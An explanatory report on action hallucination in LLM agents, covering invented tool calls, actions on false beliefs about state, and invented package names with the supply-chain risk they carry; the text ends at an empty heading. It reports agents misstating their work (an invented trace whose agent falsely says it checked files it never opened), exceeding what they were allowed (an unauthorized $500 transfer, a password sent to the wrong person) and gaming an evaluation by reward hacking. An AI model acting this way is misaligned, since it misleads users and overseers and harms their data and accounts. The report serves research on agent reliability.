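# Action hallucination in LLM agents: calling nonexistent APIs and acting on false memories of state

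## What does it mean for an agent to hallucinate an action?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, edit files, send messages or run programs. The model chooses which action to take next. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements that have no basis in fact, and an agent can make the same kind of error when it chooses an action. For example, it might call a nonexistent function or try to move files into a nonexistent folder. This is an action hallucination, and it can affect the user's files and accounts.

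### How an agent acts

The model only requests an action, and an application carries it out. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request to use one of them. The application carries out the operation, then sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

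A tool call is a structured request made up of a tool name and a set of arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page in the specification of a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives a sample call with the name `get_weather` and one argument, `location`, set to "New York". The result is a line of text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The matching entry in the tool list holds the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that specifies which arguments the tool takes, their types, and which are required. The model receives this entry and any results that come back, but never the code behind the tool. Under the protocol, a server may add or withdraw tools over time and may offer different tools to users with different permissions.

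*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several kinds of action besides tool calls: code that the agent writes and runs in a sandbox, shell commands, web requests, and clicks and keystrokes on a screen. For every kind of action, the model typically writes text that other software parses and executes. Unless that software restricts what the model can write, the model can name something that doesn't exist.

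The model's only input when it chooses its next action is its context: the instructions, the tool list, and the earlier calls and their results. The context has a maximum length, so in a long session some of it eventually has to be dropped or shortened.

### State and the agent's picture of it

The state of the environment is what is actually true of it, such as which files exist and what they contain. An agent sees only part of it. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that includes computer terminal tasks, models the state in those tasks as the file system plus the running processes, which the agent sees only in part, through the printed output of its commands.

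The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model from decision theory. There is a true state, s, which the agent cannot observe directly, and a belief state, b, the agent's running estimate of s. The agent derives its plan and action from b, but the environment responds according to s. The agent then updates b from its next observation. If b does not match s, the agent carries out an action suited to a situation it is not in.

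"Belief" is a technical term here, and most agents have no stored belief that an engineer could inspect. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluClear* that agents operating graphical interfaces work directly from the instruction, the history and the current screen. An observer has to infer an agent's beliefs from its actions. For example, a command to move a file into a folder implies a belief that the folder exists.

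An agent must keep some information about the environment's state in its context, or it can no longer track or act on that environment. The Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a server that manages a shopping cart returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must copy into every later call. If the model loses or miscopies the identifier, the agent can no longer reach the cart, even though it still exists on the server.

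### A short trace, worked by hand

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to move three monthly reports from the folder `reports` to a new folder called `archive`. The agent's tool list contains `list_files`, `create_folder` and `move_file`. The description of `move_file` is "Moves a file to a destination", which leaves out what happens when the destination is not an existing folder. In that case, the tool renames the file to the destination's name and overwrites any existing file with that name, as common file-moving commands do.

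| Step | Call | Result returned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_files("reports")` | jan.pdf, feb.pdf, mar.pdf | Nothing changed |
| 2 | `archive_files("reports")` | Error: unknown tool | Nothing changed |
| 3 | `create_folder("archive")` | Error: timed out, folder not created | Nothing changed |
| 4 | `move_file("reports/jan.pdf", "archive")` | OK | The January report became a file named `archive` |
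| 5 | `move_file("reports/feb.pdf", "archive")` | OK | The February report overwrote January's |
| 6 | `move_file("reports/mar.pdf", "archive")` | OK | The March report overwrote February's |

The agent then tells the user that all three reports are in the archive folder and that it opened each one to check it.

Step 2 is an invented call, since no tool named `archive_files` is on the list, and it wasted one step. Steps 4 to 6 rest on the false state belief that step 3 had created the folder, although an error message in the context showed that it had not. The closing message contains a false report of work, since no call in the trace (the record of the agent's calls, results and messages) opened any file.

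The false belief and the false claim reinforce each other. The agent says the reports are in the folder because it believes the folder exists, and three results reading "OK" seem to confirm the claim. The agent's closing message then becomes part of the context. If the user now asks it to delete the backup copies of everything safely archived, the most recent evidence about the archive is the agent's own statement that it checked the files. Deleting the backups on that evidence would destroy the last copies of two reports. If a summary carries only that statement into a later session, the context will no longer include the error from step 3 that contradicts it.

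### Unfaithful to what?

The most direct definition comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, a benchmark that freezes agent runs just before a likely mistake. They define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to at least one of three components of the context:

- the task instructions, meaning the goal, the constraints and the permitted actions
- the interaction history, meaning past actions and plans and the feedback on them
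- the current observations, such as the web page, file contents or tool output now in view

Invented calls fall into the first category, because the list of permitted actions counts as part of the instructions. The false folder is harder to classify. At step 4 the failed creation is the agent's latest observation, but by step 5 it is part of the history. The same false belief therefore moves from the third category to the second even though nothing about the agent has changed, and a count of errors by category would split it between the two.

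Zhang and colleagues also hold that hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions. A wrong action is anything incorrect or suboptimal that leads to an unwanted result. It may come from unfamiliarity with the software, poor planning, or a context too short to hold the relevant history. A hallucinated action comes from information that the agent fabricated or misperceived. In one of their cases, an agent that had to message several people about their passwords took an ordinary wrong action and then a hallucinated one. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but it wrote the click command incorrectly and the page did not change. They attribute this error to limited knowledge of how web pages work. Although the page still plainly showed the conversation with Mike, the agent then proceeded as though it had switched and sent Mark's password information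 to Mike.

Mistyped identifiers are a less clear case. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that clicks on "339" when the button's ID is "a339", perhaps because most other IDs on the page are plain numbers. They treat this as a hallucination but exclude such cases from the benchmark as too ambiguous and too easy for other models. A trace cannot show whether the model misread the ID or miscopied it. The action misrepresents the page either way, so it seems reasonable to count it as a hallucination, but not to draw large conclusions from such errors.

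A correct guess is a bigger problem for the subset claim. Suppose the folder `archive` had existed all along and the agent had moved the files there without checking. The action would rest on a made-up fact and still do what the user wanted. It would be unfaithful under the definition, but it could not be a hallucination under the subset claim, because nothing went wrong. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) run into the same problem in *Beyond Final Answers*, a study of agents in industrial maintenance. They require everything in a step to follow from the earlier results, the task and the agent's assigned role, so a correct statement counts as a hallucination if the wrong agent makes it. The subset claim holds only if "wrong" includes "unwarranted", which is not how most people use the word. An agent that lists the contents of `archive` to find out whether it exists is testing rather than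 guessing, so it has not relied on a made-up fact.

Then there is the file that someone else changes. An agent reads a settings file, a colleague edits it five minutes later, and the agent saves its own version over the top. The agent's picture of the file was false, yet its action fitted everything in its context. Jin and colleagues built their definition with this kind of gap in mind. Write s̃ for the information available to the agent, a for the action it prefers, a* for the best action open to it, and Q for the expected return. The action is a hallucination if

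Q(s̃, a*) − Q(s̃, a) > δ

where δ is a tolerance for small differences. Because Q depends on s̃ and not on the true state, the agent does not lose marks for facts hidden from it. Nobody can compute the best achievable policy, so human experts who see only what the agent saw stand in for it. On this test, overwriting the colleague's edit is no hallucination unless a careful expert would have reread the file first, which on a shared file an expert might well do. The verdict also changes if the newer version was somewhere in the context and the agent used the old one.

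The last hard case is a fact that has dropped out of the context. Zhang and colleagues classify errors from this cause as "merely wrong". Badave and colleagues compare each step with all earlier results in the run, assuming that the step can in principle draw on them, so they would flag an agent that contradicts a result it can no longer see. How the agent handles the missing fact matters more than this difference. Reading the file again takes only one call, and if the agent fills in a plausible value instead, that is fabrication, whether or not the real value was once in the context.

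### Rival classifications

In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead classify hallucinations by the stage of the tool call. Tool selection hallucination covers choosing an irrelevant or nonexistent tool, and calling a tool at the wrong time, for instance by repeating an identical call. Tool usage hallucination covers malformed calls, such as those with misnamed or missing arguments, and calls whose arguments the model made up. To identify made-up arguments, they check whether each argument has a clear basis in the user's query.

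This works well for invented calls, but it also includes many errors that look like ordinary mistakes, such as omitting a required argument. False beliefs about state don't fit it well. In the worked trace, step 4 uses a real tool in the right format, and the name `archive` came from the user, so only a check for premature calls might catch the error.

The survey by Lin and colleagues divides agent hallucinations into five types: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication. The "execution hallucination" category is awkward because its definition doesn't match its subtypes. The definition describes an agent that claims to have completed steps it never performed, but the two subtypes are choosing nonexistent or irrelevant tools and calling tools with incorrect, missing or fabricated arguments. An agent can make either mistake without claiming anything, and it can falsely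 claim to have finished a step without calling a tool. The survey splits false beliefs about state between perception and memorization.

The broadest proposal appeared in December 2025, and its authors revised it the following June. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask an evaluator to specify three things first. The reference world, W, fixes what is true. The view determines how much of W the model can see. The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. The evaluator then extracts the claims that an output makes or implies and marks each as true, false or unknown. In symbols, an output y for an input x is a hallucination if and only if

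there is a claim c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false

where C(y) is the set of claims and T is the marking that W and P produce. Their agent example is an instruction to click "Submit" on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that clicks `submit-btn` implies that such a button exists, and the page makes that false. If an agent has the page right and chooses badly, they call it a planning error. If it has the page right and ignores the goal, it has failed to follow instructions.

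This definition covers both errors in the worked trace. Step 2 implies that a tool called `archive_files` exists, and step 4 implies that a folder called `archive` exists, but neither does. The definition's weak point is that someone must decide which claims an action implies.

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead classify a run as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the correct one. They attribute the hallucination to the earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right. They exclude runs that visibly fail, on the ground that such failures are easy to spot. They also don't count an invented call if the software rejects it and the agent recovers to reach the correct answer.

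The table applies these definitions to three of the cases above. Some verdicts are inferences, because the authors do not discuss every case.

| Classification | Rejected invented call | Guess that turns out right | File changed by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes by the definition, no by the subset claim | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if an argument has no basis in the query | Not covered |
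| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Yes, as reliance on outdated memory |
| Liu, Gangal and colleagues | Yes | No, the claim is true | Yes, if the live file is the reference world |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Only if it spoils the final answer | No | Only if it spoils the final answer |

Much of the disagreement is about whether a hallucination is an unsupported claim or a false one. The two usually coincide, so the definitions agree on simple examples. They differ on lucky guesses, which are true but unsupported, and on well-supported beliefs that have since become false. For someone trying to make agents dependable, support seems the better test, because an agent that moves files into folders without checking that the folders exist will eventually pick one that doesn't.

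In this report, an action hallucination is an action based on fabricated or misread information. It has two main forms. In an invented call, the agent names a tool, function, endpoint, argument or package that does not exist. In the other form, the agent acts on a false state belief that its context contradicted or never supported. If a belief was sound when formed but a change the agent did not see has made it false, it is still a false state belief, but acting on it is not a hallucination. Choosing a poor tool from those available is an ordinary mistake. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's trace shows it did not do.

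"Action hallucination" has another meaning in robotics. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the term for a movement that breaks physical constraints, such as a grasp through a solid object. Their definition does not involve belief, and they prove results for a robot whose controller receives all the relevant facts about its surroundings and still produces impossible movements.

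Action hallucination also differs from gaming a test on purpose. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) contrasts two ways of failing to build a program that stores data. In one, the agent's program keeps only the random seed used to generate the data and regenerates the values on request, which passes the evaluation without storing them. This is reward hacking, which means exploiting a gap in the scoring. In the other, the program calls a compression function that does not exist. Nothing rewarded the agent for inventing the function, and running the program would expose the error at once.

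### Why an action is different from a false sentence

Unlike a false sentence, a hallucinated action gets a response from the environment, and sometimes that response corrects the mistake. Under the Model Context Protocol, a call to an unknown tool returns an error that names the tool. According to the specification, models are less likely to recover from this kind of error than from one raised inside a tool, such as a message that a departure date must be in the future. Recovery is still common enough for developers to plan around it. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before it apologizes to the user. Many invented calls therefore waste only a little time and money.

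An action can also run successfully but do the wrong thing. Steps 4 to 6 of the worked trace were all valid operations that returned "OK". Xu and colleagues argue that this makes errors during execution harder to detect, because they surface only as a misleading final answer.

Some actions also cannot be undone. A reader who doubts a false sentence can look the matter up, but the January report is gone, and Mike has Mark's password. The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. These safeguards protect against calls that look dangerous, but a person asked to approve step 4 would have seen a request to move the January report to `archive`, as the user had asked.

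## Why do models call tools that do not exist?

When a model writes a tool's name, it draws on its training as well as the tool list in its context. Researchers have studied two situations in which the name often doesn't match the list. In the first, the right tool is listed under an unfamiliar name, and the model writes a more familiar one. In the second, no listed tool can do the job, and the model goes ahead anyway, sometimes with a tool it has made up.

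### When habit overrides the tool list

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the first situation. One of its test queries asks for the euro-to-dollar rate on January 1, 2022. The tool list contains three currency tools, and the right one is `currency_conversion.get_rate`, which returns the rate on a given date. The researchers then rename this tool `fx_historical_lookup` but keep its description, so a model that reads the list can still find it. Yet models continue to call the old name, which no longer exists.

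The explanation has three steps:

1. During training, a model sees many requests paired with calls. It comes to associate a kind of request with a particular tool name and particular arguments. This habit is a tool-use tendency.
2. When the agent runs, the tool list supplies the actual name. If that name matches the tendency, the habit does no harm.
3. If the two differ, they compete. The stronger the tendency, the more often the model writes the name it expected instead of the name on the list.

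The old name does not appear in the context, so the model has to supply it. The names of the other two currency tools, which still begin with `currency_conversion`, may make this easier.

### Six versions of the same tool list

To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues took about 1,000 queries from two public test sets and gave each one six different tool lists. Every list had at most ten tools, including one that could do the job. GPT-5.6-Terra drafted the altered versions, and two authors checked and corrected them. Ye, Wu and colleagues had earlier disturbed tool lists in *RoTBench*, which tested models in five environments with different levels of noise.

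The table shows how often unmodified models made errors. The last column gives the range for four recent models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all with reasoning mode off.

| Change to the list | Currency example | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Four recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | `currency_conversion.get_rate` | 22.7% | 19.4% | 3.9–8.6% |
| New tool name | `fx_historical_lookup` | 50.4% | 47.5% | 19.6–31.4% |
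| New description | "conversion rate" becomes "mid-market reference rate" | 31.5% | 29.3% | 9.1–14.6% |
| New argument names* | `from_currency` becomes `source_unit` | 46.1% | 43.4% | 20.2–27.8% |
| All three changes* | `fx_historical_lookup` with `source_unit` | 59.6% | 56.8% | 28.4–39.1% |
| Similar tools added | `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast` joins the list | 38.0% | 36.0% | 13.6–20.3% |

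*These rows also count calls to the right tool with invalid or incorrect arguments.

Renaming one tool more than doubled the error rate of the two small models. The recent models made far fewer errors overall, but renaming raised their error rates by a larger factor. The error rate of GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of them, rose fivefold, from 3.9% to 19.6%.

These rates include calls to real but wrong tools as well as invented ones, because Qi and colleagues count an error whenever the model selects anything but the correct tool. In the currency example, a model that should call `fx_historical_lookup` might instead call `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, which exists but returns today's rate. The 50.4% is therefore an upper limit on how often Llama-3.1-8B invented a tool name, and the true figure could be much lower.

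Errors for Llama-3.1-8B also rose by almost nine percentage points when tools had new descriptions but kept their familiar names. A habit of writing those names should still lead to the right call, so some of the sensitivity must come from something else, such as difficulty matching requests to unfamiliar wording.

The renaming was also more drastic than most real software changes. New names could not share a meaningful word with the old ones, so `get_currency_rate` would not have been allowed. Each test examined only one attempt, but a working agent can often recover from a rejected call.

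### How strong is the habit?

If the explanation is right, a model should favor certain tools even when it has no list to choose from, and the queries with the strongest favorites should cause the most trouble after a change. Qi and colleagues tested both predictions on six models. They took 300 queries, removed the tool list, and had each model answer every query ten times. The strength of the tendency for a query q is the share of answers that name the most common tool:

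S(q) = max over t of n(t) / K

Here K is the number of answers, ten in this case, and n(t) is the number that call tool t. If a model calls `get_exchange_rate` in seven answers, `convert_currency` in two and `currency_lookup` in one, the strength is 7/10, or 0.7. A model that produced a different name each time would score 0.1.

They measured habits about argument names in a similar way. This time they gave the model the tool's name but not its argument schema, then compared each answer's set of argument names with the most common set. Each answer's score is the number of names the two sets share divided by the number of distinct names across both. For example, if six answers use `from`, `to` and `date` and four use `from`, `to` and `amount`, the six score 1 each. The other four share two names out of four and score 0.5 each, so the average is 0.8.

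The average strength across the 300 queries ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for tool names and from 0.57 to 0.71 for arguments. When no tool list is given, a preferred name can come only from the query's wording or from training. The experiment doesn't separate these sources, and a question about the weather could suggest `get_weather` by its wording alone. Either way, the model favors a name before it receives the actual list, and that name may not be on it.

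To test the second prediction, the researchers gave each model a list containing its preferred tool, and then a list that replaced that tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and a reworded description. They sorted the queries into five groups of about 60, from the weakest tendency to the strongest. The table gives the share of wrong selections for two of the six models.

| Model and list | Weakest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Strongest |
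|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, preferred tool listed | 5.0% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preferred tool replaced | 18.3% | 35.0% | 52.4% | 67.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, preferred tool listed | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, preferred tool replaced | 9.5% | 21.6% | 35.2% | 48.0% | 60.4% |

When the list didn't match the habit, errors rose steadily with the strength of the habit in all six models, but strength made no difference when the list did match. Argument names followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B used undefined names in 8.4% of calls in the group with the weakest habits and 35.0% in the group with the strongest. Wrong argument values rose much less, from 7.8% to 16.2%, probably because a value such as a date has to come from the request, and a habit learned in training is less likely to supply it.

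The models differ in how readily they switch away from a habitual tool name when the tool list contradicts it. A strong habit does not by itself make a model unreliable. Of the six models, Qwen-3.5-27B had the strongest tool-name habits on average and Mistral-7B the weakest, yet Mistral-7B made more errors in every group.

### Signs of the conflict inside the model

Qi and colleagues also looked for the conflict in the models' internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from it whether the tool list matched the model's tendency.

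The best probes were 87.2% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% accurate for Qwen-3.5-9B on conflicts over tool selection. For argument names, they reached 79.4% and 76.8%. The signal for tool selection was clearest around layer 20 of 32. Probe scores also predicted errors. Among Llama-3.1-8B inputs that all contained a conflict, the model chose wrongly on 19.6% of those with the lowest scores and 81.2% of those with the highest. When the researchers removed the tool list and left only the query, accuracy fell to about 53%, so the probes' accuracy did not come from the kind of request alone.

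The probes might, however, have been detecting unusual names. To check, the researchers also gave tools new names that changed the text just as much but kept the meaning clear. If a model preferred `fetch_weather_info`, for example, the conflicting name might be `geo_obs_historical` and the harmless one `retrieve_weather_data`. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Llama-3.1-8B probe's average score was 0.24 for the preferred name, 0.41 for the harmless new name and 0.81 for the conflicting one, so novelty alone explains only a small part of the signal.

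Even with this check, the probe may partly measure how poorly a tool's name fits the request, since `geo_obs_historical` is also a less informative name for a weather tool. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out every such explanation would require changing the strength of a tendency while keeping the tool list fixed, which is hard to do in a trained model. They have some indirect evidence, since several existing remedies strengthened the tendencies and also raised errors on renamed tools, an effect they call hallucination escape. The evidence that habits contribute to wrong calls is strong, but it does not show what share of invented calls they cause.

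### When no tool on the list will do

An agent may also lack the tool it needs. If a user asks it to pay a bill and it has no payment tool, it should say so or ask what to do. Xu and colleagues point out that some agents have no way to do this. If every available action is a tool call and no tool fits, any action the model chooses will be wrong.

*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for this problem. Its three levels of difficulty required a model to recognize whether the provided tools could solve a task, then plan a solution, and then work out what a missing tool would need to do. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored only 37–45% on ToolBeHonest.

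*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) introduced a more direct measure by asking the model, "Do you have the right tools to complete the task?" When a necessary tool was missing, both "no" and "I don't know" counted as correct. This is easy to score, but a model that always answered "no" would get full marks on those tasks. A model that answers correctly when asked might also fail to mention a missing tool unprompted in the middle of a job.

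Two studies from 2026 tested what agents do when a tool they need is missing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, started with tasks that three strong models could solve. They deleted the tools that appeared in every successful run, which produced 1,036 tasks. Human reviewers checked 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools. The researchers instructed each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to give a stop signal if it was not.

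Even so, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks, the best result of nine models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued on 54.6% and the small Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. The worst single result was 99.1%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on customer-service tasks that require a long series of dependent steps. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model wrongly continued more often than the 70-billion-parameter one. Failed attempts also used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early.

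Liu, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that a model should carry out one and not the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so refusing every task scores zero. They tested 17 models on eight reasons for not acting. A missing tool was the easiest, with an average score of 67%, though scores ranged from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whenever Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the solvable task in a missing-tool pair, they also stopped on the other task. There are only 30 to 39 pairs for each reason, so small differences between models mean little.

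The two studies found similar failure rates for GPT-5.5. In the paired tests, it failed to stop on about 22% of the missing-tool tasks whose solvable version it had completed, compared with 23.5% in the larger set. Some recent models therefore almost always recognize a missing tool on simple tests, while others still often fail to.

Models that lack the right tool sometimes continue without inventing one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then used an existing tool to send an unauthorized $500 transfer. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model got the right answer to a supposedly impossible task. In 91 of them, the model had not called any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized answers from public benchmarks.

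Memorization could also affect the renaming results. Cheng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both drew tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test set for tool use. A model that had seen those tasks in training would be unusually likely to use the original tool names, so renaming those tools would hurt its performance more than renaming a company's private tools would.

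Models' tool-use tendencies also contribute to wrong calls when no tool fits the task. Qi and colleagues ran two models on 348 tasks in which Xu and colleagues had replaced the right tools with irrelevant ones. Any call on these tasks is wrong, whether to an irrelevant tool or an invented one. Llama-3.1-8B made a call on 41.3% of the tasks and Qwen-3.5-9B on 37.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 47.9% on tasks where the probe detected a conflict with the model's habits and 32.2% on the rest. Habit appears to add to the problem, but a general readiness to act probably explains some of the wrong calls without a detected conflict.

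### Does reasoning make models invent more tools?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps with difficult problems, but Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that it came with more invented tools. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools and has two tests:

- In the no-tool test, the model has no tools, and the user asks it to use one by name.
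- In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

In a typical failure, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to look up a restaurant with `get_restaurant_address`, a tool it did not have. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

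The researchers compared models with more and less reasoning in four ways. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train one model to reason before calling tools. They tested distilled models, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They also tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and models released in both standard and reasoning versions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the hallucination rate with less reasoning, then the rate with more.

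| Comparison | No-tool test | Distractor test |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on tool tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Distillation, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Distillation, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
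| Reasoning version, Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Reasoning version, Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| Reasoning version, DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Reasoning version, Kimi-K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The rate of hallucinated tool calls rose in every comparison. It also rose when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B only on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, so overlearning the tool calls in training data does not fully explain the increase.

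These rates, like those for renamed tools, include more than invented calls. The grading model had instructions to mark a direct answer as a hallucination even if it mentioned no tool, because the queries need information that only the missing tool could provide. The prompt in the no-tool test also doesn't say that the model has no tools. It contains a one-line instruction to be helpful and a user message that refers to a tool as though it were there. Still, explicitly telling the model trained on tool tasks not to use any tool it had not been given lowered its rate on this test only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

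### Is reasoning the cause?

Reinforcement learning changes many things about a model, so Yin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B twice with the same data, reward function and settings. One version had to reason before calling a tool, and the other had to call it directly. Training without reasoning raised the hallucination rate on the no-tool test from 34.8% to 41.4%, while training with reasoning raised it to 90.2%. They also checked whether training had simply made the model worse at following instructions. Its scores on two standard tests of that ability fell from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, far too little to explain the jump.

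However, the version trained with reasoning also became much better at completing tasks with tools. Its average reward on these tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the version trained directly. That greater skill could itself make a model more likely to act as if a tool is available. A fairer comparison would stop training each version at the same level of skill. The experiment shows that training with reasoning caused more hallucination than training without it, but not whether the reasoning did so directly or by making the training more effective.

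Models with a reasoning switch give the cleanest evidence that reasoning during a task can matter, because the same model is tested with reasoning on and off. The effects are uneven. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on adds about four failures in 296 queries on the no-tool test and about 61 on the distractor test. The distillation results are larger but less informative, because the distilled and standard models differ in more of their training than the reasoning alone.

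Yin and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the model, but they say they lack a complete causal account. After they trained the model on mathematics, its internal representations of mathematics problems changed little, while those of tool requests changed much more. This suggested that learning to reason disrupts the model's knowledge of tools. But when they trained the model on tool tasks instead, both kinds of representation shifted by similar amounts, so such shifts don't explain why tool use in particular becomes less reliable.

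Reasoning can also reduce the problem, according to results from 2026. Cheng and colleagues ran three Qwen3.5 models with and without reasoning on tasks that lacked an essential tool. Reasoning cut the rate of wrongly continuing from 75.7% to 61.1% in the 35-billion-parameter model and from 72.4% to 57.8% in the 122-billion-parameter model, but raised it slightly, from 40.0% to 44.7%, in the 397-billion-parameter model. The researchers read the largest model's outputs and found that with reasoning it often suggested outside services the user could try, whereas without reasoning it tended to say briefly that it had no suitable tool.

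The instructions may account for much of the difference between the two studies. Cheng and colleagues told every model to decide first whether the task was possible, so the models' reasoning could address that question. SimpleToolHalluBench gives no such instruction, and a model that assumes a tool exists may reason about how to use it. For the 2026 models tested so far, the effect of reasoning varies with the model and probably with the prompt.

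## What happens when the invented name is a software package or library function?

A tool list is usually short, and the software around the agent can reject any name that isn't on it. A coding agent also has to choose package names from a far larger set that nobody puts in its context. Packages are bundles of code that other people have published, and most programs depend on them. Python programmers get theirs mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. In July 2026, PyPI held about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). The model has to recall the right name from training, look it up, or guess.

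### How a name becomes an installed program

A coding agent uses package names in two ways. An import statement, such as `import requests`, loads a package that is already on the computer. An install command, such as `pip install requests`, makes a program called a package manager download whatever the registry holds under that name. An invented name normally causes an error in an import statement, but in an install command it causes an error only if nobody has registered it.

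If somebody has registered the invented package name, the agent installs that person's code, which can start running during the installation. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload.

When an import fails, the error often prompts an attempt to install the missing package. In a case from Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, an agent wrote a program that crashed when run, then recommended installing a missing package called `starlette-reverse-proxy`. PyPI had no such package, so the installation failed. If an attacker had published one under that name, installing it would have put the attacker's code on the machine.

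Python makes this kind of mistake easier because a package's import name can differ from its install name. Programmers write `import cv2` to use a package they install as `opencv-python`. An agent that reads "No module named cv2" has to remember the install name, because the obvious guess, `cv2`, is wrong.

### Four kinds of invention

| What does not exist | Example | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
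| The package | `pip install starlette-reverse-proxy` | The installation fails, unless someone has registered the name |
| A function in a real library | `pandas.read_pdf("report.pdf")` | The program stops when it reaches that line |
| An argument of a real function | `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=...)` | The program usually stops at that line |
| A function that a newer version removed | `tf.Session()` | The program works with the old version and stops with the new one |

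The last two examples come from *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026). `tf.Session()` was a standard command in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so a model that writes it is reproducing a real but outdated call. Whether the call counts as invented depends on which version the computer has installed, and an agent can check that.

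Very few invented package names come from a model remembering packages that have since disappeared, however. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, compared 76,489 invented Python names with a list of packages that had disappeared from PyPI and found only 133 matches. Another 6,705 were real JavaScript packages that the models had offered for Python.

### How often did models invent packages in 2024?

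Spracklen and colleagues ran the study that later work uses as its baseline. They generated 576,000 code samples by giving 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Half the tasks came from popular Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. To collect package names, the researchers read any install commands in the output, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked it which packages the original task needed. They then checked each name against complete lists of the packages in the two registries.

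The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. The 19.7% therefore measures how often models name nonexistent packages when asked for a list of packages. A working agent might try to install fewer of them, since much code needs only packages that are already installed.

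Most of the invented names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two character changes of a real package, and almost half were at least six changes away.

### What has changed in newer models?

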